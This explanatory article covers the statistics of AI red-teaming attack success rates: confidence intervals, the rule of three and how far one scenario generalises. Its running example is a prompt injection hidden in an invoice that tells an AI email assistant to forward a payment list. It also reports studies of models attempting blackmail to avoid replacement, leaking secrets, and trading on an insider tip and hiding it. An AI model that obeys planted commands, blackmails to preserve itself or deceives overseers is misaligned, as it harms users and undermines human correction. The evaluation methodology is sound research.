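# How much a single-scenario attack success rate from one annotator can support

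## What is a single-scenario attack success rate?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that got an AI system to do something it should not do. The attempts come from red teaming, in which testers provoke a system to find its weak points before attackers do. Testers may try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime (a jailbreak), hide commands in an email that an AI assistant will read (a prompt injection), or stage a situation in which the system could gain from misconduct and watch what it does. Red teaming used to produce mostly descriptions of failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces percentages, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

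Some attack success rates are based on hundreds of scenarios. Many others come from one person who wrote one scenario, ran it a few times, read the responses and decided which counted as successful attacks. Other fields have long faced the problem of how much such a small test can show. Psychologists faced it when scoring exams, and doctors when judging a treatment on a handful of patients.

### The parts of the number

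A *scenario* is one fixed test situation, made up of the prompt, the role the AI system plays, the documents it can see and the tools it can use. Because nothing in it changes, a tester can run it many times. Each run is an *attempt*, which produces one response and gets one label, success or failure. "Success" means the attacker succeeded, so a high rate is bad for the system's developer. The *annotator* is the person who assigns the label. A program or a second AI model that does this instead is an *automated judge*. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

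Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for the scenario, "trial" for the attempt and "grader" for whoever or whatever does the scoring. Some testers also define ASR differently, counting a whole series of tries as one success if any of them works, which usually gives a much higher number.

Repeating an identical scenario is useful because language models choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a word other than the most likely one, and the *seed* is the number that starts the random draws. If only the seed changes, a model may refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on another.

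Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the verdict on a request changes between attempts. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds for each request, and had an AI judge sort the responses into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict across the 20 combinations. Some of this variation comes from the temperature, but roughly 13% to 24% of requests still got more than one verdict at the highest temperature, when only the seed changed. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to tiny calculation differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. Most requests got the same verdict all 20 times, so a single attempt is often a fair guide, but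 a scenario that comes out eight to two is one of the unsteady ones.

"Seed" has a second meaning. Developers also use random numbers when they train a model, and a different *training seed* produces a slightly different model, whereas the *sampling seed* only affects how a finished model answers. (Confusingly, Anthropic uses the word for something else again in Bloom, its tool for generating tests, where the seed is a configuration file that describes the behaviour under study.)

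The last part is the *run*, which means performing the whole test, including all its attempts, once on one version of the model with one set of settings.

### Eight out of ten

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI email assistant obeys commands hidden in the mail it reads. The tester writes one scenario, in which the assistant works in the accounts department of an invented company. One of its emails is an invoice with a line at the bottom asking any AI that reads it to forward the payment list to an outside address. The tester runs the scenario ten times, reads the transcripts and marks the attack as successful in eight. The attack success rate (ASR) is 8/10, or 80%.

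We know that this version of the assistant, with these settings, received the invoice ten times, and that the tester labeled eight of the transcripts "success". If the tester kept the transcripts, anyone can look up what the assistant sent and to whom.

Almost everything else could have been different. Ten new seeds might have produced six successes, or ten. The tester might have worded the hidden command differently, and wording can change the success rate a lot. In its 2026 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results from two versions of an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Against the same model, in the same 40 coding scenarios and with the same number of attempts, the older version succeeded in 9% of its attempts and the newer one in 57%.

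The rate can also depend on who annotates the transcripts. Suppose that in two of the eight successes, the assistant drafted the forbidden email but asked for permission before sending it. This tester counted both, but a colleague who counts only emails that were sent would report six out of ten from the same transcripts. The rate might also have been different if the company had updated the assistant the week before or trained it from another seed.

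Testers can also be wrong about test conditions they believe they have fixed. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" (without the extended reasoning a model can do before it answers) had used thinking because a default setting had changed. In the tests behind the 9% figure for Fable 5.1, a safety filter was rerouting requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

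### Estimate and estimand

The 9% figure may be right for a customer who uses Fable 5.1, because that customer gets the rerouting too, but it is close to useless for a researcher who wants to know how well the new model itself resists attacks. Statisticians call the quantity someone wants to know the *estimand* and the number calculated from the data the *estimate*, so the customer and the researcher have the same estimate but different estimands.

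The 80% from the email test is an estimate, and its most modest estimand is easy to write down. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ gets the label "success" and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad p = P(Y = 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the probability of a success label on any new attempt at this scenario, with this annotator, this version of the model and these settings. The tester knows the ASR exactly and does not know $p$. An assistant with $p = 0.6$ would still produce eight or more successes in ten about one time in six, and confidence intervals exist to express that kind of doubt.

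Few people care about that particular $p$ for its own sake. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a tester who wants a meaningful estimand has to specify three things: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. They distinguish the ideal rule from the human or machine judge that applies it imperfectly. People want to know the success rate under the ideal rule. In the email test, the rule exists only in the annotator's head, and the tester made up the scenario instead of drawing it from a distribution.

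The same authors distinguish three kinds of claim, using an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The *descriptive* claim is that patients in the trial survived more often on the new treatment. The *inferential* claim is that patients in general would too. The *evaluative* claim is that the new treatment is better. It depends on the inferential claim and on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects, cost and access. An evaluative claim can fail even when the measurement is done perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine someone who defines bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, but a rate based on it would have nothing to do with safety.

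The success rate from the email test can be used to estimate how often further attempts at the same scenario would succeed. Using it to estimate the success rate of hidden commands in other emails takes a longer inference. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the US standards agency's guidance on statistical models for AI testing, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score can estimate how well a model does on those questions or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two true values can differ, and NIST calculates the uncertainty differently for each.

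### Five claims from one number

People who quote a figure like the tester's 80% may mean any of the following claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. It happened.
2. It happens at about this rate in this scenario.
3. It happens at this rate in situations of this kind.
4. This model is less safe than that one.
5. This model is unsafe.

A single sound transcript can establish the descriptive claim that a behaviour happened. Some researchers deliberately claim no more than that. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute of research on deceptive AI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) quote a study of a model that managed a stock portfolio, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Because the study covered one example, its researchers declined to say how likely the behaviour was and called their result an "existence proof". Summerfield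 and colleagues credit them for the caution, but add that such caveats do not stop later writers from citing the work as firmer evidence than it is.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 samples, as labelled by an automated judge that combined another Claude model with some simple text matching. These samples support the narrow inferential claim that the rate is about 96% for this scenario and prompt fairly well, provided the judge labelled them correctly.

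The rate is much weaker evidence about other situations of this kind than about the scenario itself, and another thousand samples of the same scenario would not fix that. The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way out. For example, the emails implied that the rest of the board could not be reached. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone under the original prompt but did so 12% of the time after a small addition to it. Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. A low rate in one scenario can also be falsely reassuring. *From 8B to Frontier*, a later retest published on the forum LessWrong, found that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked secrets 49% of the time in a companion scenario.

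Fortune (2025) reported that, in the same test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash "both blackmailed at a 96% rate" and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 79%. Readers can easily take a "blackmail rate" next to a model's name as a trait of the model, and a list of such rates as a ranking. These rankings can reverse when the test changes. Against Gray Swan's older attacker, Claude Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate (3% of attempts, with thinking on) than Fable 5.1 (9%). Against the newer attacker, Opus 5 had the higher rate, 91% compared with 57% for Fable 5.1.

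The claim "This model is unsafe" requires the most support beyond the success rate. It depends on which harms matter, how often is too often, and how likely the model is to meet such a situation in use, and a count of successes doesn't provide any of these. A low rate doesn't show that the model is safe either. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar staged dilemmas, yet still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

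### Why tests stay this small

Researchers rely on a single scenario and one annotator mostly because of time and money. The blackmail experiment began with a model clicking through emails on a simulated desktop. Anthropic found this too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments and switched to plain text, giving up some realism to get more attempts. Labels also cost money. In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic calls human graders the "gold standard" but also lists them as expensive, slow and often dependent on experts. Tests can also become less useful over time, because their text can leak into the training data of newer models or the models can become too capable for them.

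Automation is making some of this easier. Anthropic used Bloom to produce sets of scenarios for four behaviours in a few days, and an AI judge did the scoring. The judge's scores were checked against 40 transcripts that people had labelled by hand, and the correlation was 0.86. New scenarios and attempts are therefore becoming easier to obtain, and more quickly than careful human judgement is.

A tester with an afternoon and no budget will still end up with something like the email test, which has too few attempts (ten), scenarios (one), annotators (one) and runs (one).

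## What can be concluded from one success, or from none?

Ten attempts at one scenario can be enough to disprove a claim that an attack never works. Suppose the company behind the email assistant claims that the assistant never obeys commands hidden in the mail it reads. If it really did forward the payment list once, the claim is false, even if the next thousand attempts all fail. Ten failed attempts would not prove the claim, because the same invoice might work with the eleventh seed.

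Software testing has the same asymmetry. It can reveal bugs but can't show that a program has none, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible cases. Dijkstra made this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* with the example of a university computer whose circuits multiplied two 27-bit numbers. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. With a language model, even trying every input once would not be enough, because the same input can produce a different response the next time.

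Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the same reasoning to tests of dangerous abilities. A success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but failures set no upper bound, because testers can't know whether they got the best out of the system. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. When a later team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Likewise, a tester whose hidden command fails ten times may have written a bad command.

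Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for such examples from their criticism of attack success rates, and an engineer who wants to fix the email assistant may need only one good transcript. But the transcript shows only that the version that produced it can obey hidden commands. If the company updates the assistant, the new version might never obey them.

### Was the success real?

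The tester's evidence is a label, which can be wrong. Statisticians measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

Take the hypotheses "possible" (the assistant sometimes obeys the hidden command) and "impossible" (it never does), and suppose the annotator mistakes a failure for a success 5% of the time. Then, for one success label,

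$$\frac{P(\text{success label} \mid \text{possible})}{P(\text{success label} \mid \text{impossible})} \le \frac{1}{0.05} = 20,$$

because the probability on top cannot exceed 1. One label therefore favours "possible" by at most 20 to 1. If a second, independent label agrees, both would have to be wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the limit rises to 400 to 1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general version: a reproduced harmful output favours "the model can do this" over "it cannot" by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure produces a false positive.

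Multiplying someone's odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives their odds after it. A sceptic who starts at odds of 100 to 1 against "possible" should move to 5 to 1 against after one label, and to 4 to 1 in favour after two, if both labels reach the limit.

A single success label is weaker evidence when an attack works only occasionally. Suppose the assistant obeys the command one time in ten, and the annotator mislabels 5% of failures as successes. A single attempt then gets a success label with a probability of about 0.145, mostly from real successes but partly from mistakes. An assistant that never obeys would get one with a probability of 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. Searching through many attempts for a success also weakens the evidence. If the tester makes ten attempts and reports that at least one worked, an assistant that never obeys would still produce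 such a report 40% of the time, so the ratio is at most 2.5.

Random slips could hardly explain eight success labels out of ten, though. At a 5% error rate, the probability of eight or more false ones is less than two in a billion. A misunderstanding could easily explain them, because an annotator who counts drafted emails as sent makes the same mistake every time. A second annotator who follows the same vague rule may repeat it, in which case the 400 falls back towards 20. For the email assistant, checking the mail server's log is an easy way to catch this mistake.

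Even a very reliable label may not be enough to establish a rare behaviour. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. They estimated the probability of a false positive at 1 in 14,000, so a positive result was almost 14,000 times as likely if Casey had the disorder as if she didn't. But only about one newborn in 250,000 has the disorder, so she had only about a 5% chance of having it. A tester who reports a behaviour that nobody has seen before might need evidence that strong, but one who reports another AI assistant obeying a hidden command doesn't, because that behaviour is not unusual.

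### No successes

Now suppose the company adds a filter, and the tester repeats the ten attempts and gets no successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but the probability of success on a new attempt, *p*, may well be higher. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find how high *p* could plausibly be, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

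With any higher *p*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so this value is a 95% upper confidence bound. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

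| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound on *p* | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It limited the rule to more than 30 cases. For smaller numbers, Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which gives 25.6% for ten attempts.

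After ten failed attacks, the filtered assistant might still obey the command one time in four. If the true rate were 10%, all ten attacks would fail 35% of the time. A company that keeps adjusting its filter and retesting until all ten fail will therefore eventually get that result, even if none of the adjustments has any effect.

The bound is easy to misread as a forecast. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who take three as a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a future sample. After 100 attempts with no success, the rate could still be 3%, and at that rate the next 100 attempts would produce more than three successes about 35% of the time.

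A first success on the eleventh or hundredth attempt shows that the attack can work, but it hardly changes the estimate of the success rate. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook calculates that the plausible range for the rate after *N* attempts shifts from 0 to 3/*N* with no successes to about 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N* with one. With 100 attempts, the upper end rises from 3% to 4.7%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and later Winkler and colleagues, discuss the example of a contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

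Winkler and colleagues think doctors should use what they already know. They assume the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and almost certainly not more than five times as risky. With the 167 clean cases added, their upper bound is 0.11% instead of 1.8%, and most of the difference comes from the starting assumption. This seems reasonable for a contrast agent with a long-established predecessor, but a newly filtered AI assistant has no such record, and the developer and a critic could each start from an honest assumption and reach very different bounds. Assumptions meant to be neutral also give different bounds. After ten clean attempts, the upper bound can be anything from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of the common ones the analyst picks.

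A failure rate that looks tiny in a test can also mean many failures in use. After 10,000 attempts with no failures, the true rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get further than yes-or-no labels allow by estimating the probability, however small, that each query produces the bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, and their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

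To help developers decide when to stop testing, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, much as ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, their upper bound on this probability remains valid when the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. But the basic method requires test inputs drawn at random from the situations the system will encounter in use, and the extension to other inputs requires a known relationship between those inputs and the ones encountered in use. A single invoice that the tester made up satisfies neither condition.

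### Fourteen patients

Doctors did find a good use for very small samples. In the 1960s, early cancer trials were mainly a way to weed out useless drugs while exposing as few patients to them as possible, according to the history *Phase II design*. Doctors generally saw little promise in a drug that shrank tumours in fewer than 20% of patients. Gehan (1961), in *The determination of the number of patients required*, proposed that they treat a small first group and drop the drug if nobody responded. If a drug works in 20% of patients, the chance that 14 patients in a row don't respond is

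$$0.8^{14} = 0.044,$$

as course slides from the University of Minnesota show. With 13 patients the chance would be 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest group that keeps the risk of wrongly dropping such a drug below 5%.

If at least one patient responds, the doctors recruit a second group, whose size depends on how precisely they want to estimate the response rate. The first 14 patients can justify stopping the trial, but they are too few to give a useful estimate. A response among them is also little reason for optimism, because a drug that works in only 5% of patients will get at least one response out of 14 about half the time. Gehan's design later lost ground to designs that formally test whether the response rate is high enough, though Grayling and Mander (2019), in *Re-formulating Gehan's design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial*, found 52 papers published since 2008 that had used it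 or a modified version.

A red teamer with fifty hidden commands to try could use Gehan's rule and drop every command that fails 14 times in a row. This would save a lot of work and lose few of the commands that succeed at least 20% of the time. Fourteen failures aren't enough for the company that runs the assistant, because leaking the payment list even 19% of the time would be a disaster. The company would want to rule out a much lower rate, say 1%, which by the same calculation takes 299 failures in a row.

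### How much a clean test should change your mind

The rule of three gives the highest plausible rate after a clean test. Kaur asks how far the clean test should shift someone's opinion between two fixed hypotheses. In one, the model produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate, $p_u$. In the other, it does so at an acceptable rate, which is a fraction *r* of the elevated one. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

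$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^n.$$

A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't help distinguish the two rates, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result supports the acceptable rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the elevated rate only from 50% to about 44%.

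The same test is much more useful when the harm in question is more common. Kaur calculates how many prompts a clean test needs to meet three standards:

| Standard | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds of the elevated rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

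AdvBench is large enough for all three at 1% but too small for any of them at 0.1%. Kaur uses this to argue both against people who trust clean benchmarks in general and against people who dismiss them.

Kaur then compares a clean test with one that produced a single harmful output. For 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, the single harmful output is stronger evidence. At 0.01%, for example, it almost doubles the odds of the elevated rate, while a clean test lowers them by less than 3%. A single harmful output can at most double the odds, because the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one.

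When the elevated rate is above 0.133%, the clean test is the stronger evidence, which Kaur presents as a surprising point in favour of benchmarks. This is less surprising given that, once the elevated rate is higher than about 0.27%, a single harmful output in 520 prompts is evidence for the *acceptable* rate, because the elevated rate would have led us to expect more of them (about five, if it is 1%). Kaur mentions this reversal, but it means that the headline comparison, in which a clean test at 1% carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, is between two results that both favour the acceptable rate. The comparison has no bearing on the claim that the model never does this, since one genuine failure refutes that claim whatever the elevated rate is.

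Kaur calculates that if 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone can run, a test that finds no harm can halve the odds of the elevated rate only if that rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that, no feasible test of this kind can certify safety, even by this lenient standard. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, the odds need to fall a hundredfold. By Kaur's formula, that raises the minimum rate to about 0.009%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because good estimates mostly don't exist, but recommends that developers who suspect one is look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

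### Kaur's assumptions and the single scenario

Kaur's formula needs independent trials. Ten attempts at the email scenario, each with a new seed and no memory of the others, are reasonably independent as evidence about *that scenario*. They are closer to one trial as evidence about hidden commands in general, because they all use the same invoice. They could also count as only one trial if the tester rewrote the command after each refusal. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last response, as having run one trial, and says the most likely way to misuse the method is to count such prompts as separate trials.

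Published results don't always make clear what the trials were. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

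The assumption of two fixed hypotheses fits a single scenario less well than a large set of prompts. Halving a rate of 1% is a sensible thing to look for across hundreds of different prompts, most of which the model refuses. In one scenario the rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and in Larsen's experiment most requests got the same verdict all 20 times, which suggests that rates near the two ends are common. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on which two rates the tester compares. Suppose the filtered assistant fails to obey the command in all ten attempts. If the tester compares a rate of 80%, as before the filter, with a rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.0000002, and the tester can be practically certain that the rate has fallen. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.95, and the ten attempts provide almost no evidence either way.

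## How precisely do a few attempts fix the rate in that scenario?

The email test had both successes and failures, so its rate could be off in either direction. To measure how far, statisticians treat the ten attempts as tosses of a biased coin. The coin comes up "success" with the same probability *p* every time, and no toss influences another. The chance of exactly *s* successes in *n* tosses is then

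$$P(S=s)=\binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}.$$

Very different success rates could have produced the tester's eight successes in ten attempts. If the true rate *p* were 50%, eight or more successes would occur 5.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, eight or fewer would occur 8.6% of the time. A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for *p*, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The method's actual share is its *coverage*, which can be well below the stated share.

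### Four intervals for eight out of ten

Let $\hat p = s/n$ be the observed rate, here 0.8, and let $z = 1.96$, the number of standard errors that leaves 2.5% in each tail of a normal distribution. Most textbooks teach the *normal* interval:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For the email test it is 0.126, so the interval runs from 55% to 105%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. With one success in one attempt, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that a single success proves the attack always works.

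The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, when it should use the true one. The *Wilson* interval, from 1927, avoids this by trying every possible value of *p*, calculating the standard error that this value would imply, and keeping the value if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

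$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

For eight successes in ten attempts, the interval is 49% to 94%. The lower end is 31 points below the observed 80% and the upper end only 14 above it, because results vary more when the true rate is near 50% than when it is near 94%.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval, from 1934, skips the normal distribution and works with the coin-toss probabilities directly. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which eight or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which eight or fewer would:

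$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{low}}^k(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{high}}^k(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-k}=0.025.$$

This gives 44% to 97%. (The exact bound for a test with no successes follows the same logic, with the whole 5% at one end.)

The *Bayesian* interval starts from a belief about *p* before the test and updates it on the results. If every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the updated belief is a Beta distribution:

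$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s).$$

For the email test that is Beta(9, 3). Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves 48% to 94%.

| Method | 1 of 1 | 8 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% | 55% to 105% | 72% to 88% |
| Wilson | 21% to 100% | 49% to 94% | 71% to 87% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.5% to 100% | 44% to 97% | 71% to 87% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 16% to 99% | 48% to 94% | 71% to 87% |

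Only the Bayesian interval lets the tester say that *p* has a 95% probability of lying inside it, and only if the tester accepts the prior. For the other three, the 95% refers to how often the method would produce an interval containing *p* over many repetitions. People often confuse the two, but for eight successes in ten attempts the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost the same, so the mistake does little harm here.

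One success gives the tester very little information, so the methods produce very different intervals for it. Ten attempts are enough to rule out that the hidden command works only occasionally, since even the widest interval goes no lower than 44%. They are too few to distinguish an assistant that obeys half the time from one that obeys nearly always. A company deciding whether to fix the problem probably doesn't need that distinction, but one measuring whether its fix cut the rate by ten points does.

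The interval narrows with the square root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts make it about a third as wide. By the normal formula, estimating a rate near 80% to within ten points takes about 62 attempts, and to within five points about 246. In Anthropic's blackmail test, 96 of 100 attempts were labelled as blackmail, which gives a Wilson interval of 90% to 98%.

### How often the intervals are right

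Suppose the email assistant's true rate is exactly 80%. All ten attempts would then succeed 10.7% of the time. In those cases, the normal interval would shrink to a single point at 100% and miss the true rate. It also misses after four or fewer successes, which is rare. Overall, the normal interval contains the true rate 88.6% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 99.4% for Clopper-Pearson.

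More attempts don't reliably solve this problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the exact coverage of the normal interval rises and falls erratically as *n* or *p* changes. For a fair coin, it is 95.1% with 17 tosses and 90.4% with 18. With 100 tosses, it is 95.2% if *p* is 10.6%, but 91.1% if *p* is 10.7%.

Their most striking example matters for safety tests, where the true rate is often small. If *p* is 0.5%, the coverage is 94.5% with 591 attempts and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which happen about 15% of the time. The upper end of the interval from such a test is just above 0.5% with 591 attempts but just below it with 592, so with 592 the interval misses the true rate.

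Textbooks usually warn readers to use the normal interval only when the sample is big enough, for example when both *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) are at least 5. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from eleven popular textbooks and found them little help. Forty tosses of a fair coin easily meet the condition above, but the interval's coverage is still only 91.9%. For 40 attempts or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% than the uniform prior does. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because it guarantees at least 95% coverage by making intervals wider than they need to be. For larger samples, they suggest adding two successes and two failures to the data, then using the normal formula. This also works fairly well for small samples. For the email test, it turns 8 of 10 into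 10 of 14 and gives an interval of 48% to 95%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, made the same case to people who test language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval when samples are large. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 attempts. For each size, they drew 100 true rates at random, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and simulated 200 tests at each rate, for a total of 80,000 tests across the four sizes. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

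The normal interval performed badly at all four sizes. Even with 100 attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage at the smaller sizes can be calculated exactly. If every true rate is equally likely, a test with three attempts is equally likely to end with zero, one, two or three successes. Half of these tests therefore end with no successes or three, which shrinks the normal interval to a single point, so average coverage is only about 50%. The same calculation gives about 77% for ten attempts and 87% for thirty.

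The *bootstrap* draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies among them. Its coverage was also well below target, and it has the same weakness at the extremes, because resampling ten successes can only produce ten successes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even with three attempts. Clopper-Pearson overshot, with coverage of over 99% for three attempts and about 98% for ten. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and point out that both take only a line or two of code.

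The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with rates that clustered around 50%, around 83% and around 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem shrank with more attempts.

Rates for single scenarios probably cluster near 0 and 100%, as Larsen's results suggest. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near those extremes, and for eight successes in ten attempts it gives an interval of 50% to 96%, close to the uniform prior's 48% to 94%. With ten attempts, avoiding the normal interval matters much more than choosing among the others.

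### Asking the same model again

All four methods assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. This is usually reasonable for a finished model with fixed settings, and the successes should then vary as coin tosses do. However, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an article for the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that testers often still treat language models as if they gave one fixed answer, and that they use error bars inconsistently.

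Across Larsen's four models, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average share of requests whose verdict differed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1. Temperature can also change the success rate itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that versions of a small Llama model fulfilled more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while versions of a Mistral model showed no clear difference. An attack success rate (ASR) measured at one temperature is therefore an estimate for that temperature only.

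Answers can vary between attempts even at temperature zero, a setting that might be expected to remove the randomness. The AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

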